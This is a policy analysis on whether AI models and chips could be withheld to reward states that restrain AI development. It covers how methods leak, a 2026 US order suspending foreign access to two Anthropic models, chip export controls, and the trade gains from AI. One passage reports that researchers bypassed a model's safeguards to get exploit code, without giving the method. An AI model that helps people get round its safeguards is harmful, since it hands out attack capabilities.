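If a leader has 100 times a follower's compute, both budgets stay fixed, and methods available to both improve sixfold a year, the follower reaches the leader's starting point after about 2.6 years. By then the leader's effective compute has also grown 100 times, so it still has 100 times as much as the follower. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They also expect the lead to grow, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some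 of their methods secret.

Their argument implies that a shorter lag does not necessarily mean more leakage. Suppose leader and follower both increase their compute fivefold a year, close to the recent trend for the largest models, while shared methods improve sixfold. Effective compute then grows thirtyfold a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by about eight months. If the value of AI doubles yearly, leakage is 0.63. If methods instead improve sixteenfold a year, the lag falls to just over six months. But if the value of AI follows effective compute, it now grows 2.4-fold a year, and leakage is still 0.63. Faster progress shortens the lag but increases the value the follower loses in each month of it, and these effects cancel out, so leakage depends on the ratio between the two sides' compute.

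Since 2023 the access effect has been easy to see. Even *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which rejects claims of steady exponential gains, estimates that matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, now costs 600 times less. The leaders have also kept reaching new capabilities first. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period in their data, while the share of the top model's performance accounted for by scale rose from 77% to 88%.

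The prediction that the lead will grow has less support. The gap in training compute between open and closed models has widened, but Epoch AI says open models' lag in capability has stayed roughly constant. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, so the calculation above would put those two companies at least eight months behind. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. Copying may explain the difference, as may differences in compute among Chinese developers.

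Not every advance at the frontier comes from more compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release with about a fifth of the compute. A follower with few chips could in principle do something similar. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* summarises a review that found the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test, so a state without much compute will mostly have to wait for others' discoveries.

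Some of those discoveries also help large developers more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The switch to the Transformer accounted for 72% of the efficiency gains measured in the paper. These experiments were tiny, so it is very uncertain whether the result extends to modern training runs. If it does, a small state could gain much less than a large company from the same paper.

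### How a method travels

Anyone can read a published paper, including governments outside the club. Released code and weights are more useful, because a developer can run them, see what works and build on them. Leading developers also learn from published work and releases, and Epoch AI notes that big laboratories still follow the academic literature. An open-weight release from China may help an American company as much as it helps a non-member.

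Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but higher pay draws many to leading American companies. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A club could restrict what former employees disclose, but companies would find it hard to prove that an engineer had reused an idea rather than come up with it independently.

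Sometimes the news that something works is enough for others to come close to reproducing it. In late 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than any earlier system. A small academic team knew its general design but not its exact structure or training recipe. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. The team did this without the AlphaFold 2 paper, which was published on the same day as its own.

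### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months later, and published both the weights and the method. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1. A tenfold saving every four months would compound to a thousandfold saving in a year, which is another reason to be wary of estimating rates from pairs of models.

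Four months is quick, since Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run even if a follower knows exactly what to do. That would leave DeepSeek little more than a month to work out the method, so it had probably begun before o1 appeared. OpenAI may also have finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true gap longer. Epoch AI also reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic had reproduced the idea within about two weeks.

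The case doesn't cleanly separate the spread of methods from the copying of models, because US agencies accuse DeepSeek of training R1 on American models' answers. But those answers would mostly have served as examples, and DeepSeek also had to work out how to run reinforcement learning on a large scale. On some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, yet several other developers had their own within months of o1's release. If the value of AI doubles yearly, even a lag of the full four months between o1 and R1 would mean leakage of 0.79. DeepSeek also published its recipe, so developers in any country could then use it.

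A later case took about as long. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building working attacks, by Z.ai's own figures. This is weaker evidence of how fast methods spread, because nobody outside the companies knows whether Z.ai used Anthropic's techniques or its own.

The idea got out even sooner with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. About a week after the launch, Mint's *AI models that don't explain themselves* named the reported technique, "recurrent depth", in which a model does some of its reasoning without spelling it out in human language. A rival then knows what to try, but still has to find out how to train such a model.

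### What secrecy could change

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by closing a fixed fraction of its lag each month as the leader's methods leak out. In a simplified version, suppose the follower's own research moves at half the leader's pace and the lag is steady at four months. The follower then loses half a month each month through slower research and regains it from the leader's methods, so it closes an eighth of the lag each month. If secrecy halves that fraction, the lag eventually settles at eight months.

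The lag would grow slowly, reaching about six months after a year. If AI's value doubles yearly, leakage would then be 0.70, just below the 0.72 threshold of the state in the earlier invented example, so that state would join. But secrecy doesn't slow the follower's own research, so it wouldn't keep a frozen frontier ahead permanently.

Companies seem to be guarding more information. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside testers could publish. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a study of how innovations build on each other, gives a reason to think such secrecy works. Competitors who can see the best solution improve it in small steps, while those who can't see it need a larger leap to surpass it.

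However, *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on working inside an AI company, argues that inside knowledge adds less than people suppose, partly because companies release models soon after finishing them. That may be changing. In November, Mills (2026) reported such fears from more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the same report, that the debate inside both companies includes whether to keep future models for internal use only. If a model is never released, outsiders can't copy its answers or learn from its launch that a new approach works.

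The same models increasingly do the research. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from almost nothing in February 2026, and that about 30,000 AI agents work there at any time. AI agents don't take jobs at rival companies or discuss their work at conferences, and as they do more of the research, fewer people need to know how a new method works. Epoch AI also expects the companies with the most compute to speed up their own research more than others can. Followers will have AI researchers too, since they can run open-weight models from a few months earlier, but they will have fewer of them and less compute for experiments. The shift to AI researchers seems the most likely reason for methods to spread more slowly over the next few years, although nobody has yet measured such an effect.

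Restraint may require countries to share their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes *Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a US–China deal under which each side could see all of the other's AI research. Any experiment that one researcher could run, including retraining a model, would be open to everyone. Inspectors could then spot dangerous work early, and neither side would need to fear a hidden breakthrough. But a club that extended this rule to every member would give dozens of governments its best methods, and any of them could leave a year later and keep what its researchers had learned.

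## Attempts to deny access: the June 2026 model order and the chip controls

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI from foreigners by cutting off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026 and by restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Neither measure created a restraint club, since no foreign state could gain access by limiting its own AI development. They are still the most direct evidence of how much a government can withhold, for how long and at whose expense.

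### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners that defend computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees.

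Export rules normally cover a class of goods and bind everyone who sells them. The department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that particular sales need a licence. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One is a 2018 law that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

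The letter also treated an answer sent over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if the software stayed on the server. A bill before Congress would give the department the power it was now claiming. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. If the customer is right about that, the United States would need a new law before it could withhold models on a club's behalf.

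The department acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result. If it is correct, the order withheld none of the hacking ability that had alarmed officials, because foreigners could get it from other models.

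Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that a government could restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary can already do, or restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Hoefer sees a serious case for the second, broader test, because nobody can take back a capability that has spread and the test would be easier to administer. For a club that uses access as a reward, however, only the narrower test makes sense, because a state won't give up anything for abilities it can find in a free model.

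The government's motives remain unclear. Some reports say officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer notes that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

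A customer's internet address and bank card give some idea of where the customer is, but they don't show the customer's nationality. The difficulty also extends beyond Anthropic's own website. According to a guide for businesses in National Law Review, sales software, programming tools and automated agents may all send requests to a model without the user choosing it. An American firm whose software used Fable 5 could have broken the order if one of its contractors was Canadian.

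A club would have an easier task because it would withhold models from states, and AI companies already refuse service country by country. It could also give the companies months to prepare. But it would face much the same problem with software that has a model built in. A ministry in a non-member state could buy an accounting package from a member's company and get a frontier model with it.

On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement, for Mythos 5 only. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos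 5 only to a set of US organisations, and was still working with the government on access for partners abroad.

According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. These terms applied only to Anthropic and required nothing of foreign governments, although most of the people who had lost access to Fable 5 for legal reasons lived under those governments.

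### What users and governments did meanwhile

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models, publishes how much text each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used these figures to follow the shutdown. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The analysis concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

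The same data support a weaker conclusion. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week during June, so Anthropic was handling over a fifth more text at the end of the month than in the week before Fable 5 came out. The analysis's daily counts imply that GLM models already had nearly 2% of the traffic before the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a few days after the shutdown began, so some developers would have tried it even without the shutdown.

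Developers had started moving to Chinese models well before June. Fortune (2026) reports that US models' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from roughly 70% to about 30% in a year. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) notes that the four most-used models on the platform in the week before the order all came from Chinese companies. The cause was probably price, since DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens from V4 Pro, against $50 for Fable 5. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, so a hospital or bank would probably have moved less.

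A European Commission spokesman responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences, which would have replaced one American supplier with another. On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) interpret the plan as an admission that Europe lacks control over frontier AI.

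European researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models such as Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. Röttger's advice would suit a club's founders because it treats access as negotiable. Rieck's proposal would make Europe less dependent on anything a club could offer.

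Most European companies have done neither. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that they still put performance ahead of independence from American suppliers.

### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and few companies had built it into their products. Forrester's *Total Recall* therefore concludes that the order probably did little damage to business customers. It warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life, when more customers depend on it.

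Anthropic's losses also seem to have been small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared one forecaster's estimates before and after the order. Forecast annualised revenue for May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, because most of it came from models the order did not cover. The estimated chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low estimate of its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the department lifted the order, the low estimate recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November, earlier than the forecaster had expected.

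These figures do not include the damage the order did to the United States' standing as a supplier. Every government now knows that the president can cut off a friendly country's access overnight. Suppose the invited state in the earlier example thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its access to models will fail when it needs it. It would then value that access at 45 instead of 60, and the whole package at 85 instead of 100. The highest leakage at which it would still join falls from 0.72 to 0.67. A club could repair some of this damage with a treaty that limits when suppliers may cut off members' access, but the suppliers would have to give up some freedom to act in an emergency.

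The episode also shows that a government may have to force its own companies to withhold a model. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and the company's chief executive had resisted.

### Releasing a model to chosen organisations

Developers have had less trouble withholding models they never put on general sale. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. They included Japanese and South Korean institutions. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic offered it to the organisations that already had the preview.

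Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to take a similar approach with GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and expected to offer it more widely within weeks. OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it over the following days. The version on general sale refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only approved users get broader access.

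An approved list is easier to enforce than a ban on foreigners because the developer only has to identify a few hundred customers and deny access to everyone else. The exemption of 26 June covered the partners' foreign employees, so it replaced a test of each user's nationality with a list of trusted organisations. An approved organisation could still pass on answers for others to train on, but the developer can watch 200 customers far more closely than millions.

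A developer that limits a model to a few early users turns away nearly all its customers, so the arrangement rarely lasts. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and OpenAI planned to open most of Astra's abilities within days. Only the hacking tools stay restricted for longer. Early users may pay more, which recovers a little of the lost revenue. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) notes that the June models cost less than half as much as the preview.

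These lists also named companies and agencies, so a bank could be on one regardless of its government's view of limits on AI. A club would have to let member governments nominate organisations and remove those of any state that left. This would be a modest change to a working system, but it would give members little more than a head start of weeks or months in one field.

### What it takes to run a free model

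Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it takes chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so just storing one copy requires 18 of them. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities could not hold it.

Smaller models fit easily, so the limit is how many people they can serve. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chip produces 500 tokens a second from a smaller model, or about 43 million a day. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions might use 10,000 tokens a day. An office worker whose AI agents write and test software all day might use a million.

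| Chips | People asking questions | Workers using agents |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69,000 | 690 |
| 750 | 3.2 million | 32,000 |
| 23,000 | 99 million | 1 million |

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 23,000 chips would cost some $710 million, plus electricity and buildings. A refusing state could therefore give its citizens a decent chatbot with very few chips, but it would need a large supply before agents could do much of its office work. Chip controls take away more of the benefit as people use AI more heavily.

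The state could also pay a foreign company to run the open model. Many American firms do this for their customers, and Chinese models can handle so much of OpenRouter's traffic partly because chips outside China can run them. A non-member could easily get around a chip embargo unless the club also restricted what its members' data centres could sell.

### Where the chips are and who uses them

Chips are easier to control than software because somebody has to make each one and ship it. A handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them.

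Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research organisation RAND, observed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. But chips in one country may be used by companies from another. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in the same discussion that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it served ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. ByteDance was also a leading customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. Counting chips by location would therefore understate the computing capacity China could use.

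The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that advanced chips needed a US licence if they were going to any of about 40 countries, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated. A Chinese company therefore could not freely buy the chips in Malaysia, but the rules allowed it to rent time on chips that someone else owned there.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that US officials think Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and that Malaysia will make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These steps show that governments take smuggling seriously, but they don't show how many chips have reached China.

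### What the controls on China have achieved

The controls seem to have limited how much compute Chinese developers have. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that Chinese companies are "not on the cutting edge because of the export controls". Anthropic spends far more on compute than companies such as MiniMax, which fits his view. But American companies have far more revenue and easier access to capital, so there would have been a gap even without the controls.

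The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. When DeepSeek released V4, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier, in line with outside estimates. That is a short lag after nearly four years of restrictions, and copying, better algorithms and rented chips all helped to narrow it. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up or moved ahead, so the short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed.

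Denying chips to China also gave it a reason to make its own. According to Gordon, China's drive for technological self-sufficiency accelerated with the first controls in 2022. By May 2025 US officials were worried enough about the results to publish guidance on Ascend chips, designed by the Chinese company Huawei. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports their warning that using the chips "risks violating" US export rules. The warning implies that there was demand for the chips outside China. A state that a restraint club cut off from American chips could ask Huawei for replacements, if Huawei had any to spare after supplying Chinese customers.

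The United States came closer to a system of graded access with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, put 18 countries in a favoured tier, and limited how many chips some data-centre operators could place in each of the others. It also controlled exports of advanced models' weights. The Biden administration published the rule a week before leaving office, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. States weighing a club's offer would have reason to ask whether a new American administration would keep it.

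### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power. It applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or any of about 20 other places under US arms restrictions, such as Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will give such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

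According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts selling restricted amounts of compute to a Chinese company also needs authorisation, even if it bought its chips lawfully years ago. Suppliers must check who owns the data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train or provide models on a restricted company's behalf, which should make it harder to evade the rule through an intermediary.

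A company limited to 750 H100s could not compete at the frontier. At the speeds assumed earlier, the chips could perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly the present scale, would take 70 years. But a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which Epoch AI estimates at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would take less than seven months. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixteenfold a year, the lower of MIRI's estimates for catching up, then in two years 750 chips could match today's frontier with a run of about 100 days.

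The threshold also applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company might rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. Training one large model across those chips would be awkward, but they would work well for answering customers' questions, since each question can go to any machine.

Data-centre operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain licences, so nobody yet knows how well the rule works. The department will review applications case by case, so it could approve many.

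Enforcement depends heavily on countries that earn money from the trade. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the five countries with a higher risk of diversion, although American companies there are exempt if they file reports. The department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A club would also need a way to penalise countries that leave enforcement to others. Washington has also tried persuasion through Pax Silica, a coalition on chip supply chains.

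The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Within five months the United States had withdrawn its order on two models, dropped its unenforced control on weights and tightened its controls on chips. Its officials seem to regard chips as a more workable target than models or their weights.

### Whether chips could carry a club alone

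O'Keefe, Belfield and the MIRI team all make chips central to their schemes, and Belfield would withhold nothing else. In the earlier invented example, access to models was worth 60 to the state and chips were worth 40, and the state lost 28 by joining, after counting the small gain in safety. If every model leaks, the state still joins as long as the club can deny it chips worth 28, so no more than 30% of the chips' value can leak.

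Belfield's argument that nobody can stockpile chips for long makes denying access look achievable. If a state buys all the chips it wants and then leaves the club, while members double their compute every year, after two years it has a quarter as much compute as a comparable member. Better algorithms would let its old chips do more, but they would do the same for members' chips. The state would keep the uses of AI it already had and miss most of the new ones. The office-work example also supports this, since a state that wants AI agents throughout its economy would need more than a few smuggled crates of chips.

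The evidence from China is less encouraging. China has rented chips abroad, designed its own chips, and trained models that trail the frontier by months, so a state of its size and skill would probably get more than 30% of the value. A smaller state has fewer engineers and no chip designer like Huawei, but it would also attract less scrutiny, and it might want only a chatbot that a few hundred chips can run. Such a state would value the club's chips at less than 28 and stay out even if no chips leaked.

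The threat to withhold chips therefore depends heavily on whether China is a member. If China joins, as in MIRI's plan, the rules would cover both American and Chinese chip designers, and a refusing state would have almost nowhere to buy chips. If China stays out, as Belfield expects, the threat works only while Chinese chips remain too scarce or too weak to replace American ones, and the controls encourage China to improve its chips.

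MIRI's limits are also much tighter than anything the United States has tried. Under the November rule, a Chinese company can rent, without a licence, enough compute to exceed the treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 51 days. An embargo meant to preserve an American lead can ignore amounts of that size, but a club that fears a single dangerous model would have to track far smaller groups of chips in every country.

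### Comparing models and chips

| Benefit | How well denial works | How long it has lasted | Who loses revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on general sale | Stops ordinary users at once; resellers and false accounts get round it | 19 days for Fable 5 | The developer and firms that build on its model |
| Closed model for chosen organisations | Works well while the list is short | Days to about two months for general use, longer for hacking tools | The developer |
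| Open weights | Fails once the developer publishes them | Not at all | Nobody, since the model is free |
| Chips | Limits heavy use and large training runs; leaks through smuggling and Chinese substitutes | Since 2022 for China | Chip designers and manufacturers |
| Rented compute | Untested at this scale | Since November 2026 | Cloud companies and data centres, many of them abroad |

A provider can switch off a model in minutes, but chips already delivered keep working for years. A club that wanted to punish a departing member quickly would need control over models or rented compute. Withholding chips would be a slower threat, but the club could keep it up for longer.

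The two American measures also hurt different people. The June order took a new product from customers in every friendly country and from Americans too, and The Next Web reports that several outlets attributed its reversal partly to industry criticism and fear of foreign rivals. The chip controls fall mainly on one rival, but they have spread to friendly states as they tightened. Holland & Knight warns that the November rule will immediately disrupt some Israeli chip designers, because Israel is not among the countries whose designers qualify for easier treatment.

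Chip makers lose less by refusing a sale when chips are scarce. If a chip maker can't meet demand, it can sell the chips it withholds from China to another buyer, perhaps at almost the same price. A software company with spare capacity loses the whole profit on each customer it refuses, since it could have served that customer along with all the others. AI companies that are short of chips lose less by refusing a customer, because they can use the compute to serve someone else. If chip production caught up with demand, each refused sale would cost the seller more, and club members would be more tempted to supply the holdouts.

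## Economic estimates of who gains from AI, directly and through trade

A state that has no frontier models and no chips to run them can still buy from countries that have both. Its hospitals can order drugs that foreign companies designed with AI, and its factories can import cheaper machines. Denying the state access to AI therefore takes away only part of AI's benefits, and how large a part depends on how much of the benefit comes through trade.

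### How countries gain from AI they do not use

Cheaper imports are probably the largest of these gains. When several foreign manufacturers use AI to cut their costs, competition pushes down the price of their exports. The importing country's gain is roughly its imports as a share of income, multiplied by the percentage fall in their price. If imports equal 30% of income and become 7% cheaper, the country is about 2% better off. It gains much less if a single company makes the product, because that company can cut its costs and keep the old price.

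Foreign services can improve too. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* describes Nuru, an app that helps farmers in Kenya and other East African countries identify crop diseases. It relies on satellite images and cloud computing, often from foreign providers. A club could cut off a service like this, but doing so would punish farmers for their government's decision.

Scientific results are harder to withhold. An inventor has to describe a new drug to patent it, and once the patent expires any competent manufacturer can make it. Google DeepMind has put AlphaFold's predicted structures for about 200 million proteins in a free database, so laboratories can use them without running the model. Trade may also spread AI research. The WTO found that when two countries trade 10% more in services that can be delivered online, their AI patents cite each other 2.6% more. This is a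 correlation, and countries with strong AI research may just trade more of these services.

A non-member's pension funds can also own shares in AI companies. In the WTO's simulations, the return on capital rises by about 14 percentage points relative to wages, because AI services replace workers and need a lot of equipment. Countries with large foreign investments would receive part of that return. Most poor countries own few foreign shares and would receive almost none of it.

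### How much of the value innovators keep

Nordhaus, who devised the climate club, estimated in a 2004 working paper that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, and that nearly all the rest goes to customers through lower prices. He used figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept much of the value, profits should have risen strongly whenever productivity grew quickly, but he found only a weak effect.

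He estimates that innovators keep about 7% of an innovation's value at first, and that their share shrinks by about a fifth each year as competitors catch up. With future benefits discounted by 9% a year, the innovator's share of the total is 0.07 × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20), or about 2.2%.

A revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), extended the analysis to major industries and again found that producers captured a tiny fraction of the gains. The title refers to an alchemist who learns to make gold but forgets that its price will then fall. Nordhaus blamed the same mistake for the 1990s bubble in technology shares.

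His figure is an average over half a century of American innovation, and AI may differ. A few companies with large data centres may keep their lead longer than a typical inventor, at least while chips are scarce, but they may lose it sooner if open-weight models keep following within months. The figure also describes the division of gains between producers and customers, who may live in the same country. States that can buy AI usually gain far more than they pay, so losing access could hurt them. But the buyers' own customers also gain, and a club can't easily find them all.

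In the more recent *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI tools for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion over 2024 for 82 million users. The main developers took in about $7 billion from American users that year. Their revenue was about 7% of the two sums combined, which matches Nordhaus's figure for a new innovation, though some of that revenue went on running the models.

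The ratio has probably changed since 2024, when many people used free versions. Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion by August 2026, so users now pay for a larger share of the value they get. People in a poorer country would also ask for less than $98 a month.

### Which countries gain in the trade models

*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) describes the model behind the WTO's simulations. In the model, AI takes over some tasks from workers in each industry and raises productivity there. It also makes trade cheaper by helping with translation, logistics and official paperwork. AI services are a separate industry that buys chips and electricity and sells to other industries. The WTO ran the model to 2040 under different assumptions about how far poorer countries catch up.

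In one scenario, countries with poor digital infrastructure don't catch up at all. In another, they close half the gap with the best. A third adds wider and more productive use of AI. The table gives the percentage gain in national income in 2040 compared with a world without AI's advances.

| Group of countries | No catch-up | Better infrastructure | Better infrastructure and wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
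| Exporters of AI services | 13.8 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Importers of AI services | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| High-income | 13.7 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Middle-income | 10.6 | 12.4 | About 14 |
| Low-income | 7.6 | 11.0 | 15.3 |

No group loses in any scenario. Even without catch-up, countries that import AI services gain 78% as much as those that export them, and with wider use they gain 96% as much. In a fourth scenario, countries that are bad at producing AI services get better at it, which adds almost nothing to their income. Most of the benefit in this model comes from using AI, regardless of who produces it.

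If a national AI industry adds so little, a typical state would give up little income by agreeing not to build frontier models. The cost of restraint, c, would then be low, which favours a restraint club. Governments may still want their own models for defence or to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, and the simulations don't include the value of either.

The simulations provide less evidence about leakage, because no scenario cuts a country off from AI. The importers in the table buy AI services freely. The scenarios in the table also differ in which workers AI helps most, as well as in infrastructure. AI is assumed to help highly skilled workers most in the scenario without catch-up, and medium-skilled workers most in the other two. This probably explains why high-income countries do best when nobody catches up.

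The total gain is very uncertain. The WTO based its productivity gains on a study by Aghion and Bunel, whose median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu expects about 0.07 points, while the consulting firm McKinsey's most optimistic case is 3.4% a year. In 2024 the WTO projected that AI would raise world trade by 14% by 2040. A year later, after adding more ways for AI to affect trade, it projected 34 to 37%.

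If Acemoglu is right, the value of the club's benefits (V) might be a tenth of what the WTO's figures imply, and few states would accept burdensome limits to get them. But all three productivity estimates date from 2023 or 2024, so they don't reflect what AI agents could do by 2026.

IMF researchers Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Impact of AI* that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Their model accounts for how much of a country's work suits AI, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Better preparation and access narrow the gap but are unlikely to close it. In the WTO's most favourable scenario, by contrast, low-income countries gain most because they start furthest behind and catch up quickly, though few of them have caught up that fast with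 earlier technologies.

### Countries that could lose

Averages for large groups can hide countries that lose. Countries that sell services AI can now perform are the most exposed. The WTO mentions transcription, translation and customer support, and warns that AI could narrow poorer countries' export opportunities or encourage rich countries to bring outsourced work back.

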